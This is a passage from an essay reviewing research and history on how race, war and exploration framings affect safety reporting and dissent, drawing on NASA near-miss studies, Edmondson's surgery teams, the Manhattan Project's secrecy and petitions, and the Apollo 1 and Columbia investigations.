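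Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980 and led both trials, so replication by other researchers would be valuable. The wider evidence is consistent with his results. His slides cite a meta-analysis of 202 studies in which safety climate correlated 0.53 with following safety rules and −0.24 with injuries. We can't tell from these correlations which came first, because an accident can also convince a crew that management doesn't care.

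### Emails about one-to-one meetings

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports an experiment at Sandoz, then a division of the drug company Novartis. For six weeks in 2021, managers in two groups got emails encouraging them to meet each team member alone every week, along with a one-page guide. One group's guide was about needs, with instructions to ask what mattered to the employee in the long run, such as career hopes or time for a life outside work. The other group's guide was about tasks, with instructions to ask what stood in the way of the employee's best work. Managers in a control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

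The fullest results are in Silvia Castro's doctoral thesis (Fernández Castro, 2025, *Managing Culture*), which covers 544 teams with more than 4,300 employees. The needs guide raised psychological safety by 2 percent (0.14 standard deviations). The tasks guide had about half that effect, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, the needs guide helped most in teams that started with low psychological safety, and the tasks guide worked in teams that started with moderate psychological safety.

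That is a small gain, but it came from a handful of emails that managers were free to ignore. Employees may have liked the extra attention, whatever the content of the conversations. In the 138 teams whose calendars the researchers could analyze, managers with the needs guide held about a quarter more one-to-one meetings, while managers with the tasks guide held hardly any more. The analysis also left out those of the more than 1,000 randomized teams that had too few survey answers before or after, which could distort the comparison if the emails affected who answered.

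The change was also limited to the team. When the company asked staff whether they felt free to speak their mind in the organization as a whole without fear of negative consequences, Castro and colleagues found no effect on their answers. An engineer in such a team might feel safer telling her own manager about an odd reading but no safer telling the director, who usually gives the mission speeches, that the schedule is too tight.

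Fernández Castro reports that teams with more psychological safety before the trial also felt more secure about taking informed risks. At a drug company, that might mean trying a new way to organize a sales visit. In a laboratory with dangerous equipment, a manager who makes people comfortable speaking up might also make them comfortable with bolder experiments. But the trial measured feelings on a questionnaire and did not count how often people raised concerns or took risks.

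### Near misses at NASA

The research closest to the engineer's problem concerns near misses, which are easy to mistake for successes. If a probe's parachute opens late and the probe lands anyway, its team can conclude either that the parachute nearly failed or that the design has a margin to spare. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people tend toward the second conclusion and feel safer afterward. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk she would calculate. An engineer may know that a valve has a 5 percent chance of failing on each flight and still feel easier about it after four good flights, although the chance on the fifth is still 5 percent. (Pieces of foam had hit the space shuttle on many flights before one fatally damaged Columbia, an accident that a later section covers.)

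For *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers then analyzed a database of anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions to study when people do notice near misses. Reporting rates for near misses were higher when the organization had a stronger safety climate and when the project's stakes were higher. Together, the two factors produced more reporting than their separate effects would predict.

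In these records, reporting rates rose with the importance of the mission. This is evidence, at least for technical problems, against the prediction from ethical fading theory that a grand purpose makes people less likely to raise concerns, however the mission is framed. If that prediction were right, the most important missions should have had the lowest reporting rates, and a good safety climate could at best have made up some of the loss. The records fit better with the idea that people become more watchful when they have a lot to lose.

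Important missions could report more near misses for other reasons. They probably have more engineers watching more instruments, and stricter rules about what those engineers must write down. They may also be more complicated, and so have more near misses to report. And a flagship mission is important whether its manager calls it a race, an adventure or a job, so the database offers little evidence of how much of the effect a description alone could produce.

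The follow-up laboratory experiments partly address this problem, because the number of engineers or instruments on a real mission can't affect what participants in a laboratory notice. Safety climate and project stakes each made participants more likely to tell a near miss from a success. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) tested something closer to mission framing. In three studies, both business students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after receiving subtle messages that promoted a sense of accountability, the project's significance and risk aversion.

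Psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of subtle cues, so these studies would be less convincing if the NASA records didn't agree with them. The experiments also studied observers judging how an event had turned out. Observers lose nothing by calling a lucky landing a near miss, whereas the test engineer would lose nine days by making a similar call.

A race speech usually conveys both importance and urgency, which can affect safety differently. An engineer who hears that a device will save thousands of lives has a reason to repeat a test, but hearing that only the first laboratory to finish will count gives her a reason to skip it. The NASA research varied importance but not urgency. Anomaly reports are also a normal part of an engineer's job and go through an official channel. Telling a director that her launch date is reckless takes more courage, and people might do it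 less often on an important mission even while they file more reports.

### Surgeons who presented a new operation as something to learn

The exploration frame has had little testing so far, apart from the example of Joe's journey with cancer, which involved little exploration. The best field evidence comes from heart surgery. *Framing for Learning* (Edmondson, 2003) studied 16 hospitals where teams were learning a less invasive operation. In the usual operation, the surgeon splits the breastbone and can see and touch the heart. In the new one, the surgeon works through a small cut between the ribs and blocks the main artery with a tiny balloon that she can neither see nor feel. She depends on the anesthesiologist, who follows the balloon by ultrasound, and on colleagues who watch its pressure, so it is more dangerous than before if a nurse notices a problem and stays quiet.

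Edmondson distinguishes two ways of presenting such a project. In a learning frame, the leader presents the work as a challenge full of unknowns that takes everyone's help to meet. In a performance frame, the leader presents it as much like normal work, with a plan the leader already knows and everyone else carries out.

She describes four hospitals in detail, under invented names. At Mountain Medical Center, a junior surgeon told the team that they had to make the operation work and that he had to become a partner instead of a dictator. At Janus, the chief surgeon talked about the benefit to patients and about needing the team's skills. Staff at both hospitals said they spoke up freely, and both hospitals adopted the operation. At Chelsea, a famous surgeon who had already done 60 of these operations thought he had little to learn and expected the others to know their jobs. At Decorum, the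 chief surgeon called the operation "a marketing thing", and a colleague said the point was to keep up with other hospitals. A nurse there said that if she sensed a problem, she might whisper to the anesthesiologist. Chelsea and Decorum eventually abandoned the operation.

Of the four hospitals, Decorum came closest to a race frame, since its staff believed they were doing the operation because other hospitals were. Its surgeon still split the breastbone, though with a smaller cut than usual, partly because the team considered that safer. If this one hospital is any guide, staff who talk about competitors may still stay silent within the team, and their surgeon may still choose a cautious technique.

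Mountain's surgeon kept the risks tightly limited, which matters to a research director who wants to copy him. He kept the same team for the first 15 operations and chose patients with similar conditions for the first 30. Janus took on harder cases only after about 40 operations. An earlier section raised the worry that staff who see themselves as explorers will treat every surprise as part of the adventure and carry on. These two surgeons talked about learning but postponed the difficult patients until their teams had practiced on simpler ones.

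The limits, the practice sessions and the careful choice of team members are also the main reason to doubt that the words made the difference. Mountain did six of the operations in its first week, when most hospitals did one or two. Its surgeon also often wore a head camera to show the others what he saw, which could give nurses more to speak up about. At a fifth hospital, the surgeon first treated the operation as a matter of a few new components and used whichever staff were available. After six unexpectedly hard cases, he began to describe it as a team task, and the next 15 went much more smoothly, but he had also brought back the people who had attended the training.

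Edmondson chose the four cases so that seniority, management support and type of hospital would not be associated with success, which makes those explanations less likely. This selection does not correct for hindsight, because people on a successful project may remember it as more open than it was. Edmondson also defined success as continued use of the technique rather than less harm to patients, so a team that failed by this measure may have made the safer choice by dropping a difficult operation.

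Edmondson's companion paper, *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), analyzes all 16 teams. Coaching by the leader correlated at 0.70 with how easily people spoke up. With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and Edmondson treats such results as a test of whether the idea is plausible. She found that effective leaders both gave a convincing reason for the change and played down their own status. At one hospital, a nurse dropped a vein the surgeon had just removed for a graft. The surgeon said nothing and went to get another, and people around the hospital were still telling the story when Edmondson's team interviewed them.

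A director's mission speech can convince staff that their work matters, but if the director then humiliates someone for a mistake, staff would also learn that it is unwise to admit errors.

### Chief executives' priorities and war talk

*Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) used official data from 2002 to 2011 to compare employee injuries at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Companies whose chief executives focused more on avoiding losses (a prevention focus) had fewer injuries than those whose chief executives focused more on pursuing gains (a promotion focus). This matches the result from the helicopter simulator's complex mission, but with real injuries.

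Qian and colleagues think that executives who pursue gains impose heavier workloads. If those workloads cause the injuries, changing only the language executives use would not lower the injury rate. The link between promotion focus and injuries was stronger when business conditions offered more room to grow. The link between prevention focus and safety was weaker after stock analysts had downgraded the company, perhaps because cautious executives then worried more about letting down shareholders than about hurting workers.

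The executives may also not be the cause. A board that wants to expand quickly will look for a chief executive who likes expansion, and a fast-growing company hires many new workers, who may have more accidents because they don't know the machines yet. Companies can differ, too, in how honestly they record injuries. A company whose executive dislikes bad news might report a lower injury rate even though its workplace is more dangerous.

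Donal Crilly, who worked on that study, and João Cotter Salvado (2025) also studied war metaphors in 999 presentations in which American companies announced acquisitions to financial analysts between 2004 and 2016. When the share of war-related words in a chief executive's presentation was one percentage point higher, the analysts' reports were at least 20 percent more negative. That is a large difference in wording, equal to 30 extra war-related words in a presentation of 3,000. The reaction was stronger when the company already had a large market share, when a few firms dominated its market, and when investors were nervous.

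Salvado and Crilly conclude that analysts hear war talk as a sign of aggression and undue risk. An executive who talks about battles may also be more likely to overpay for a competitor, in which case the analysts would have disliked the acquisition however he described it. The researchers measured negativity by counting positive and negative emotion words in the reports, so an analyst who merely repeats an executive's language about attacks and threats could also seem gloomier than she is.

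Analysts judge executives from outside the company and lose nothing by criticizing one, so their reports don't show how employees respond to the same speech. Employees may also conclude that the boss likes risk, and take more of it themselves. Or they may recoil, as the imaginary sales staff did when their own chief executive declared war on the competition.

### Misconduct for the employer's sake

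A stirring mission may also make people identify with their employer, so that its successes and failures feel like their own. This could lead them to do wrong on the employer's behalf, which Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) called unethical pro-organizational behavior. Unlike in moral licensing, employees do this to help their employer. Examples include exaggerating the quality of a product to customers and withholding bad news about it.

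Umphress and her colleagues surveyed employees in two field studies. Strong identification with the company was associated with more misconduct on its behalf, such as misleading outsiders, only among employees who also believed strongly in returning favors. These employees may have felt that they owed the company something, or they may have expected it to repay them later, which would be an ordinary incentive.

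In three studies in China and the United States, Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon (2016) found that employees who identified more with their organization were more willing to find excuses for wrongdoing and reported more misconduct on its behalf. The connection was stronger among those who saw more competition in their industry. Critics of describing work as a race fear a similar effect, since leaders can influence how much competition employees perceive. But industries that seem competitive usually are, so the surveys can't separate the effect of perceived competition from that of actual competition.

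Surveys of this kind have a more basic weakness. The same people report both their loyalty and their misconduct, so someone who wants to sound devoted may exaggerate both. Misconduct could also lead to loyalty, if people who have lied for a company come to identify with it because that makes the lie easier to live with. One of the three studies by Chen and his colleagues was an experiment, which helps establish which comes first, but it used imaginary scenarios, so participants were only guessing how they would act.

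Loyalty could make the test engineer more willing to report problems inside the laboratory and also more willing to hide them from outsiders. Because she cares about the laboratory, she might take the odd reading to her manager within the hour and then help him keep it from an inspector.

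## War, secrecy and dissent in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was literally a war effort. General Leslie Groves ran it for the US Army from 1942. Scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the rare kind of uranium that can sustain an explosion, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on reactors. People now compare AI programs to the project, as a later section describes. The project is relevant here because its staff left a detailed record of what they had to hide and what they objected to, while the experiments so far barely covered secrecy.

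Many of the scientists also believed they were in a race with Germany. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, Feynman says his Princeton colleague Robert Wilson broke the secrecy rules and described the work to recruit him. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis. About three minutes later, by his account, he thought on his own about Hitler getting the bomb first. By four o'clock he had a desk and was doing calculations.

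### Compartmentalization and the case for open discussion

Groves kept the project secret mainly through compartmentalization, which meant each person knew only what their job required. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by Atomic Archive, secrecy also let leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

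The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos in April 1943 over the project's secrecy rules. He told Oppenheimer that they meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back", according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early months. Oppenheimer stayed and argued for an exception, insisting that the scientists needed a weekly colloquium to solve hard problems. He got the colloquium, and scientists with the right badge could discuss the whole bomb within the laboratory.

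This openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who lived in Feynman's dormitory and was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He would have had less to pass on if he had known only his own part of the work.

Technical disagreement seems to have been easy at Los Alamos. Feynman told Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, that he was crazy, and Bethe made him a group leader. When Niels Bohr visited, he asked to talk with Feynman before meeting the senior physicists because Feynman was the only one who would tell him an idea was bad. The others apparently held back because they were in awe of Bohr, not because of the war or the Army.

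Feynman also describes something close to a test of mission framing. The Army had sent young soldiers with engineering ability to run punched-card machines that calculated the bomb's energy release, but nobody told them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose, and the soldiers were thrilled to learn they were "fighting a war". They began working nights without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

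That is nine times the earlier rate. The war and the Army had been there all along, but other things changed besides the lecture. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anyone, and the group started running two or three problems at once. The lecture itself gave the soldiers useful facts as well as a cause. Someone who knows that a higher pressure means more energy can notice when an answer looks wrong.

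### How secrecy created a danger at Oak Ridge

Staff at Oak Ridge had trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and the instructions from Los Alamos didn't help. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, despite the Army's objections. According to Feynman, Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They said they would. When he asked whether it would explode, they were surprised to hear that it might.

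The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required, about 20 kilograms by Feynman's recollection, and assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more effectively. Feynman said a hundredth as much material could start a reaction in water. Such a reaction wouldn't destroy the plant as a bomb would, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

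Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much material could safely come together, one for solutions and one for dry powder. Feynman went to Oak Ridge with the results and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because some large lots of boxes stood on opposite sides of the same wall. The staff could fix this simply by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and spacing the boxes farther apart.

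A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow such rules unless they understood them. Using a line Oppenheimer had given him, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up small groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could cause an accident.

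Feynman told this story thirty years later to entertain an audience, with himself as the hero. The Nuclear Museum's profile of him confirms that he helped engineers at Oak Ridge calculate how to store material without an accidental chain reaction, but the dialogue and the five-minute decision come from his memory. Most of the danger was also still in the future when Segrè visited, since the plant had produced very little purified uranium.

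If the story is broadly right, encouraging people to speak up could not have fixed this failure. The workers at Oak Ridge stayed quiet because they didn't know the fact that would have worried them, not out of fear. The Army officers who decided what people at Oak Ridge needed to know didn't know it either, so they couldn't have seen that their rule was dangerous.

### Why most of the staff stayed

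From early on, the staff racing to build the bomb were mistaken about its intended target. On May 5, 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed where to use the first bomb and favored a Japanese fleet in the Pacific. Makhijani (1995) reports in *“Always” the Target?* that Bethe and other surviving scientists were astonished when he asked them about this, because they had assumed that Germany was the target.

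The leaders did believe they were in a race with Germany. They preferred Japan as a target partly because German scientists would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than Japanese scientists would, and in August 1943 the committee still thought Germany might get a usable bomb first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found that the German program had made almost no progress. Secrecy apparently slowed the spread of this news, so people went on believing in the race after it was over. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) says that scientists lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe, months after the mission's finding.

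Groves distinguished the race with Germany from the wider war. In March 1945 he recorded a conversation in which he and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead (quoted in Byers 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*). The project could still be framed as part of the war effort after the race ended because the war with Japan continued.

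Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he asked to go home. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the accusations were false, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

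Holdren writes in the obituary *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. His colleagues never heard his reasons, so his departure is poor evidence of how persuasive those reasons would have been.

When Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

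Early in 1945 Robert Wilson, who by then headed a research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting there on the "Impact of the Gadget". In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he says Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with Army intelligence. Wilson held it anyway, and about twenty people came to an unheated building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

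Oppenheimer came too and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that countries would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. The group concluded that it should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, because otherwise the military might keep it secret and the countries would plan the peace without knowing about it. So the scientists' dislike of secrecy became a reason to continue. Wilson called their conclusion a "rationalization".

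Feynman explained it differently. He said they had started for a good reason, and then the work became a pleasure and "you stop thinking". That sounds like ethical fading, whereas the people at Wilson's meeting noticed the moral question and found an answer. Both accounts are recollections from decades after Hiroshima, and men who regretted the bomb might prefer to remember that they hadn't been thinking.

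### The Franck Report, the poll and the petition

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory put their objections in writing. On June 2, 1945, Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, briefed its staff on the Interim Committee, a group advising the government on atomic policy. Seven scientists chaired by James Franck finished a report on June 11. They argued that other countries could build a bomb within a few years no matter what the United States kept secret, and that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the weapon to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

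The Franck Report came too late to affect the Interim Committee's advice, because the committee had agreed on June 1 to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Compton forwarded the report with a note that Byers thinks he wrote to weaken its effect. On June 16 a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, rejected a demonstration. Its report, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, cites an obligation to help save American lives. Military censors later inked out parts of every copy of the Franck Report.

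Compton also had his staff polled in July. Daniels (1945) reports in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that about two thirds of the academic staff in the groups polled cast secret ballots, 150 in all.

| Preferred use of the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
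| An experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Secrecy and no use in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who worked under Groves, added the first two rows and later wrote that 61 percent had favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But adding the second and third rows shows that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. Both majorities include the same 69 ballots for a "military demonstration", which nobody had defined. It could have meant bombing an empty island or a naval base.

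The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, tried to reach the president directly. In his first petition, in early July 1945, he asked that the United States not use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. According to Szilard in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people in Chicago signed it. He argued for dissent in the letter he sent with copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, noting that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes.

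Szilard softened the petition to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it on July 17. In the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, counts about 150 signers across three petitions, at least 67 of them at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition.

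Szilard reluctantly agreed to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on July 19, Compton passed it to Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. It reached the office of the secretary of war on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. An assistant put it in a secret file, and President Truman never saw it. According to a 1946 War Department memo, the authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had had their chance to comment through the panel.

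After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition, which he said contained nothing secret. Groves wanted it classified anyway. In a letter that Gest quotes, an officer guessed that Groves was worried readers might conclude there had been "some dissension in the project". The government didn't release the petition until 1958. Gene Dannen, a historian who transcribed it, found two later lists that sorted signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and in many cases recorded when they had stopped working for the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

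### The war frame and the Army's rules

Some scientists chose secrecy before any law required it. In 1939 Szilard urged physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, in case Germany used their results. The French group refused, but by 1940 fear of Germany had led American physicists to set up a voluntary system for withholding such papers, although the United States was not yet at war.

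The Army's secrecy went much further and relied on force as well as persuasion. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, officially with the staff's consent. Project documents carried warnings about the Espionage Act. Officers in Chicago ordered scientists to discuss political questions only in twos and threes, but younger staff organized seminars anyway. Most of these scientists accepted that they should keep secrets from Germany but resisted keeping them from each other. A war speech alone would probably have produced secrecy toward Germany but not among the scientists themselves.

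Military discipline didn't stop all dissent. The Chicago signers included a staff sergeant, over whom the Army had more authority than it had over civilians. At general meetings, Feynman complained that the laboratory kept its bomb secrets in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks. He picked the locks to show they were insecure, and the laboratory bought better cabinets. The project acted on complaints that helped its work but filed away those about its purpose.

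Chicago and Los Alamos are also worth comparing, because scientists at both sites faced the same enemy and worked under the same Army. Byers points out that Chicago had solved most of its major problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was rushing to assemble the bombs. Scientists at Chicago wrote the Franck Report and the petition, whereas at Los Alamos Wilson held a meeting. This suggests that the deadline did more than the war frame to keep people from raising moral objections. The comparison is imperfect, since Szilard and Franck happened to be in Chicago, and Oppenheimer, whom many of his staff revered, was discouraging such talk at Los Alamos. Los Alamos also had the freest technical discussion in the project, but that freedom evidently didn't extend to whether to use the bomb.

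### Dangerous work during and after the war

The scientists took the most alarming concern anyone raised seriously, which is evidence against the idea that war talk simply made people reckless. In the summer of 1942 Teller asked whether a fission bomb could get hot enough to ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone on Earth. Oppenheimer travelled to see Compton about it, and Bethe and others calculated that the air would lose heat much too fast for the reaction to spread. The best-known written analysis, by Teller and two colleagues, is from August 1946, a year after the first test. They also found that ignition was very unlikely but recommended more work on the problem.

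Scientists could raise a frightening possibility in the middle of a war, and their colleagues would check it. But those colleagues were building the bomb, and secrecy meant that no outsider could review their reasoning. The result of their calculation also allowed the work to continue, and the opposite result would have been a much harder test of the project's leaders.

Some staff did take risks in their enthusiasm. On the night of November 3, 1943, a team including the physicist Louis Slotin was loading uranium into a new reactor at Oak Ridge. The directors had left strict instructions not to start a chain reaction until they arrived in the morning. At four in the morning, Slotin was knocking on their doors. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, write that the directors had overestimated how much uranium a chain reaction would take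 and perhaps underestimated the team's enthusiasm.

The two most famous accidents at Los Alamos happened after the fighting had stopped. On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core. He dropped a brick onto the core, setting off a burst of radiation, and died 25 days later. On May 21, 1946, Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, holding two halves of a metal shell apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

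Neither man was racing Germany or trying to end the war with Japan. They may have kept habits from wartime, when there was more reason to hurry, and the laboratory was preparing for new bomb tests in the summer of 1946. Experts who have done a dangerous procedure many times also tend to trust their own skill, as the research on near misses would predict. Two accidents are too few to show which of these mattered most. There were also accidents during the war, including an explosion that killed two men at a uranium plant in Philadelphia in September 1944. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped doing these experiments by hand and ran them by remote control from a safe distance.

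## Spaceflight, nuclear submarines and OceanGate

Accident investigators can demand emails, recordings and test data that organizations normally keep private. Several of their reports cover projects whose leaders described the work in distinctive terms. NASA raced the Soviet Union to the Moon and later called its Space Shuttle "operational". The company OceanGate sold trips to the Titanic wreck as exploration. The US Navy's nuclear submarines are a useful comparison because the Navy applied very strict safety rules while it too was competing with the Soviet Union.

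### Haste before the Apollo 1 fire

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch on the ground when a fire started in their capsule. The cabin held pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inward, so the crew could not open it against the rising pressure, and all three died.

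NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board reported that April. It mainly faulted the capsule, which had too much flammable material, vulnerable wiring and no quick way out. Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. According to the board, the Apollo team was so devoted to the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The team seems more likely to have overlooked the danger than to have knowingly risked three lives for a deadline.

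The board also found signs of haste. When the manufacturer delivered the capsule, 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding, and engineers issued another 623 afterward. But a complicated new spacecraft might arrive unfinished even without a race, and the board did not try to separate the effect of the rival from that of the deadline.

Gene Kranz, who led NASA's flight controllers, blamed haste more directly. According to his 2000 memoir, *Failure Is Not an Option*, he told his staff at a meeting the following Monday that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule" and that none of them had stood up and told the program to stop. He had them write "Tough and Competent" on their blackboards and never erase it. "Tough" meant answering for what they did or failed to do, and "competent" meant taking nothing for granted.

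Kranz wrote this account more than thirty years later, and not much of what followed can be credited to his speech, since NASA also redesigned the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and flew no astronauts for 20 months. But it still had the same rival and deadline, so an organization can evidently become more careful in the middle of a race. NASA was still willing to take some risks. In December 1968 it sent its second crewed Apollo flight around the Moon, earlier than planned, partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because a Soviet crew might have got there first.

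### A Shuttle called "operational"

NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational in July 1982, after four test flights. Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven people. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and knocked a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) spent six months looking for the causes, including those in NASA's history and culture.

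The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the accident's organizational causes, along with factors such as tight budgets, schedule pressure and the compromises that had won approval for the Shuttle. A developmental vehicle is one whose engineers are still finding out how it behaves. Edmondson drew a similar distinction between surgeons who presented a new operation as something to learn and those who presented it as normal work.

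The board connected the label to staffing through a 1995 review led by Chris Kraft, a former NASA flight director. Kraft's team called the Shuttle mature and reliable, and recommended that NASA supervise its contractors less and trim its safety and quality staff. The board judged that description inaccurate. NASA handed much of the daily work to a single contractor, and the Shuttle workforce fell from about 30,000 people in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. NASA was short of money and would have looked for savings whatever it called the Shuttle, but the label made those savings easier to defend because a mature system seems to need fewer people watching it.

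The label also affected which surprises counted as problems. The original design requirements did not allow foam to hit the Shuttle, but it did so on flight after flight. On a test vehicle, someone would have had to explain each strike, but on an operational one, strikes were treated as damage to repair before the next launch. The near-miss problem also recurred here. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, managers under schedule pressure increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had gone well anyway.

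Testing suffered for the same reason. The board criticized NASA for relying on past success instead of testing why parts weren't meeting their specifications. Nobody had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the front edge of the wing. When investigators fired one at a wing panel in 2003, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

### The countdown on managers' screens

NASA was then trying to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the launch, which was more than a year away. SpaceRef describes it as showing the months, days, hours, minutes and seconds remaining. The article argues, much as Zohar and Polachek do, that what leaders constantly emphasize outweighs safety slogans. The screensaver presented the work as a race without using the word "race", much like the hypothetical vaccine company's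 count of days.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam had come off during another flight and hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the goal of finishing Node 2 on time encouraged managers to keep flying. It called the delivery date an "artificial requirement", but missing it would have had real consequences because the station was far over budget and NASA's leaders had promised the White House and Congress that they could keep to a plan. The screensaver therefore partly reflected real pressure on managers, and the board's evidence can't show that they would have acted differently with a different screensaver.

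During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the shuttle's wing in orbit, and managers refused. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling that decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He cited the NASA posters that said "If it's not safe, say so". He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it. He didn't want to go over the heads of the people in charge.

### NASA's culture survey of 2004

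After the accident, NASA hired BST, a consulting firm, to assess and change its culture. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reports a survey of all NASA employees. The response rate was 45.2 percent overall but only 14.4 percent at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a university runs for NASA. BST compared the answers with those from 222 other organizations, so a score at the 62nd percentile is better than the scores of 62 percent of them.

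| What the questions measured | NASA's percentile |
|---|---|
| Speaking up to a coworker about safety | 98 |
| Reporting incidents and deviations | 97 |
| How coworkers treat each other | 92 |
| Safety climate | 78 |
| Trust in management | 77 |
| Communication about safety with people higher up | 62 |
| Feeling that the organization cares about its staff | 46 |

NASA's employees were among the most willing to challenge a colleague, but they were much closer to average at raising safety concerns with their superiors. That matches Rocha's behavior, and it would also describe a test engineer who discusses an odd reading with colleagues but not with the director. NASA's score of 62 for upward communication is still above the middle of the table, so an organization can be better than most at it and still lose a spacecraft because engineers couldn't get through to managers.

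Executives rated safety climate higher than staff without management duties did, at 4.21 versus 3.89 on a five-point scale. Employees also saw the largest gap between words and actions in the leaders furthest above them, who also give the speeches about the mission. Staff thought tight budgets were compromising safety.

Employees with more than 35 years at NASA, who had joined in time for the race to the Moon, gave higher scores than those in mid-career. The Apollo mission may not be the reason, because employees with less than five years of service also gave higher scores on most of the scales, and people who dislike an organization rarely stay for 35 years.

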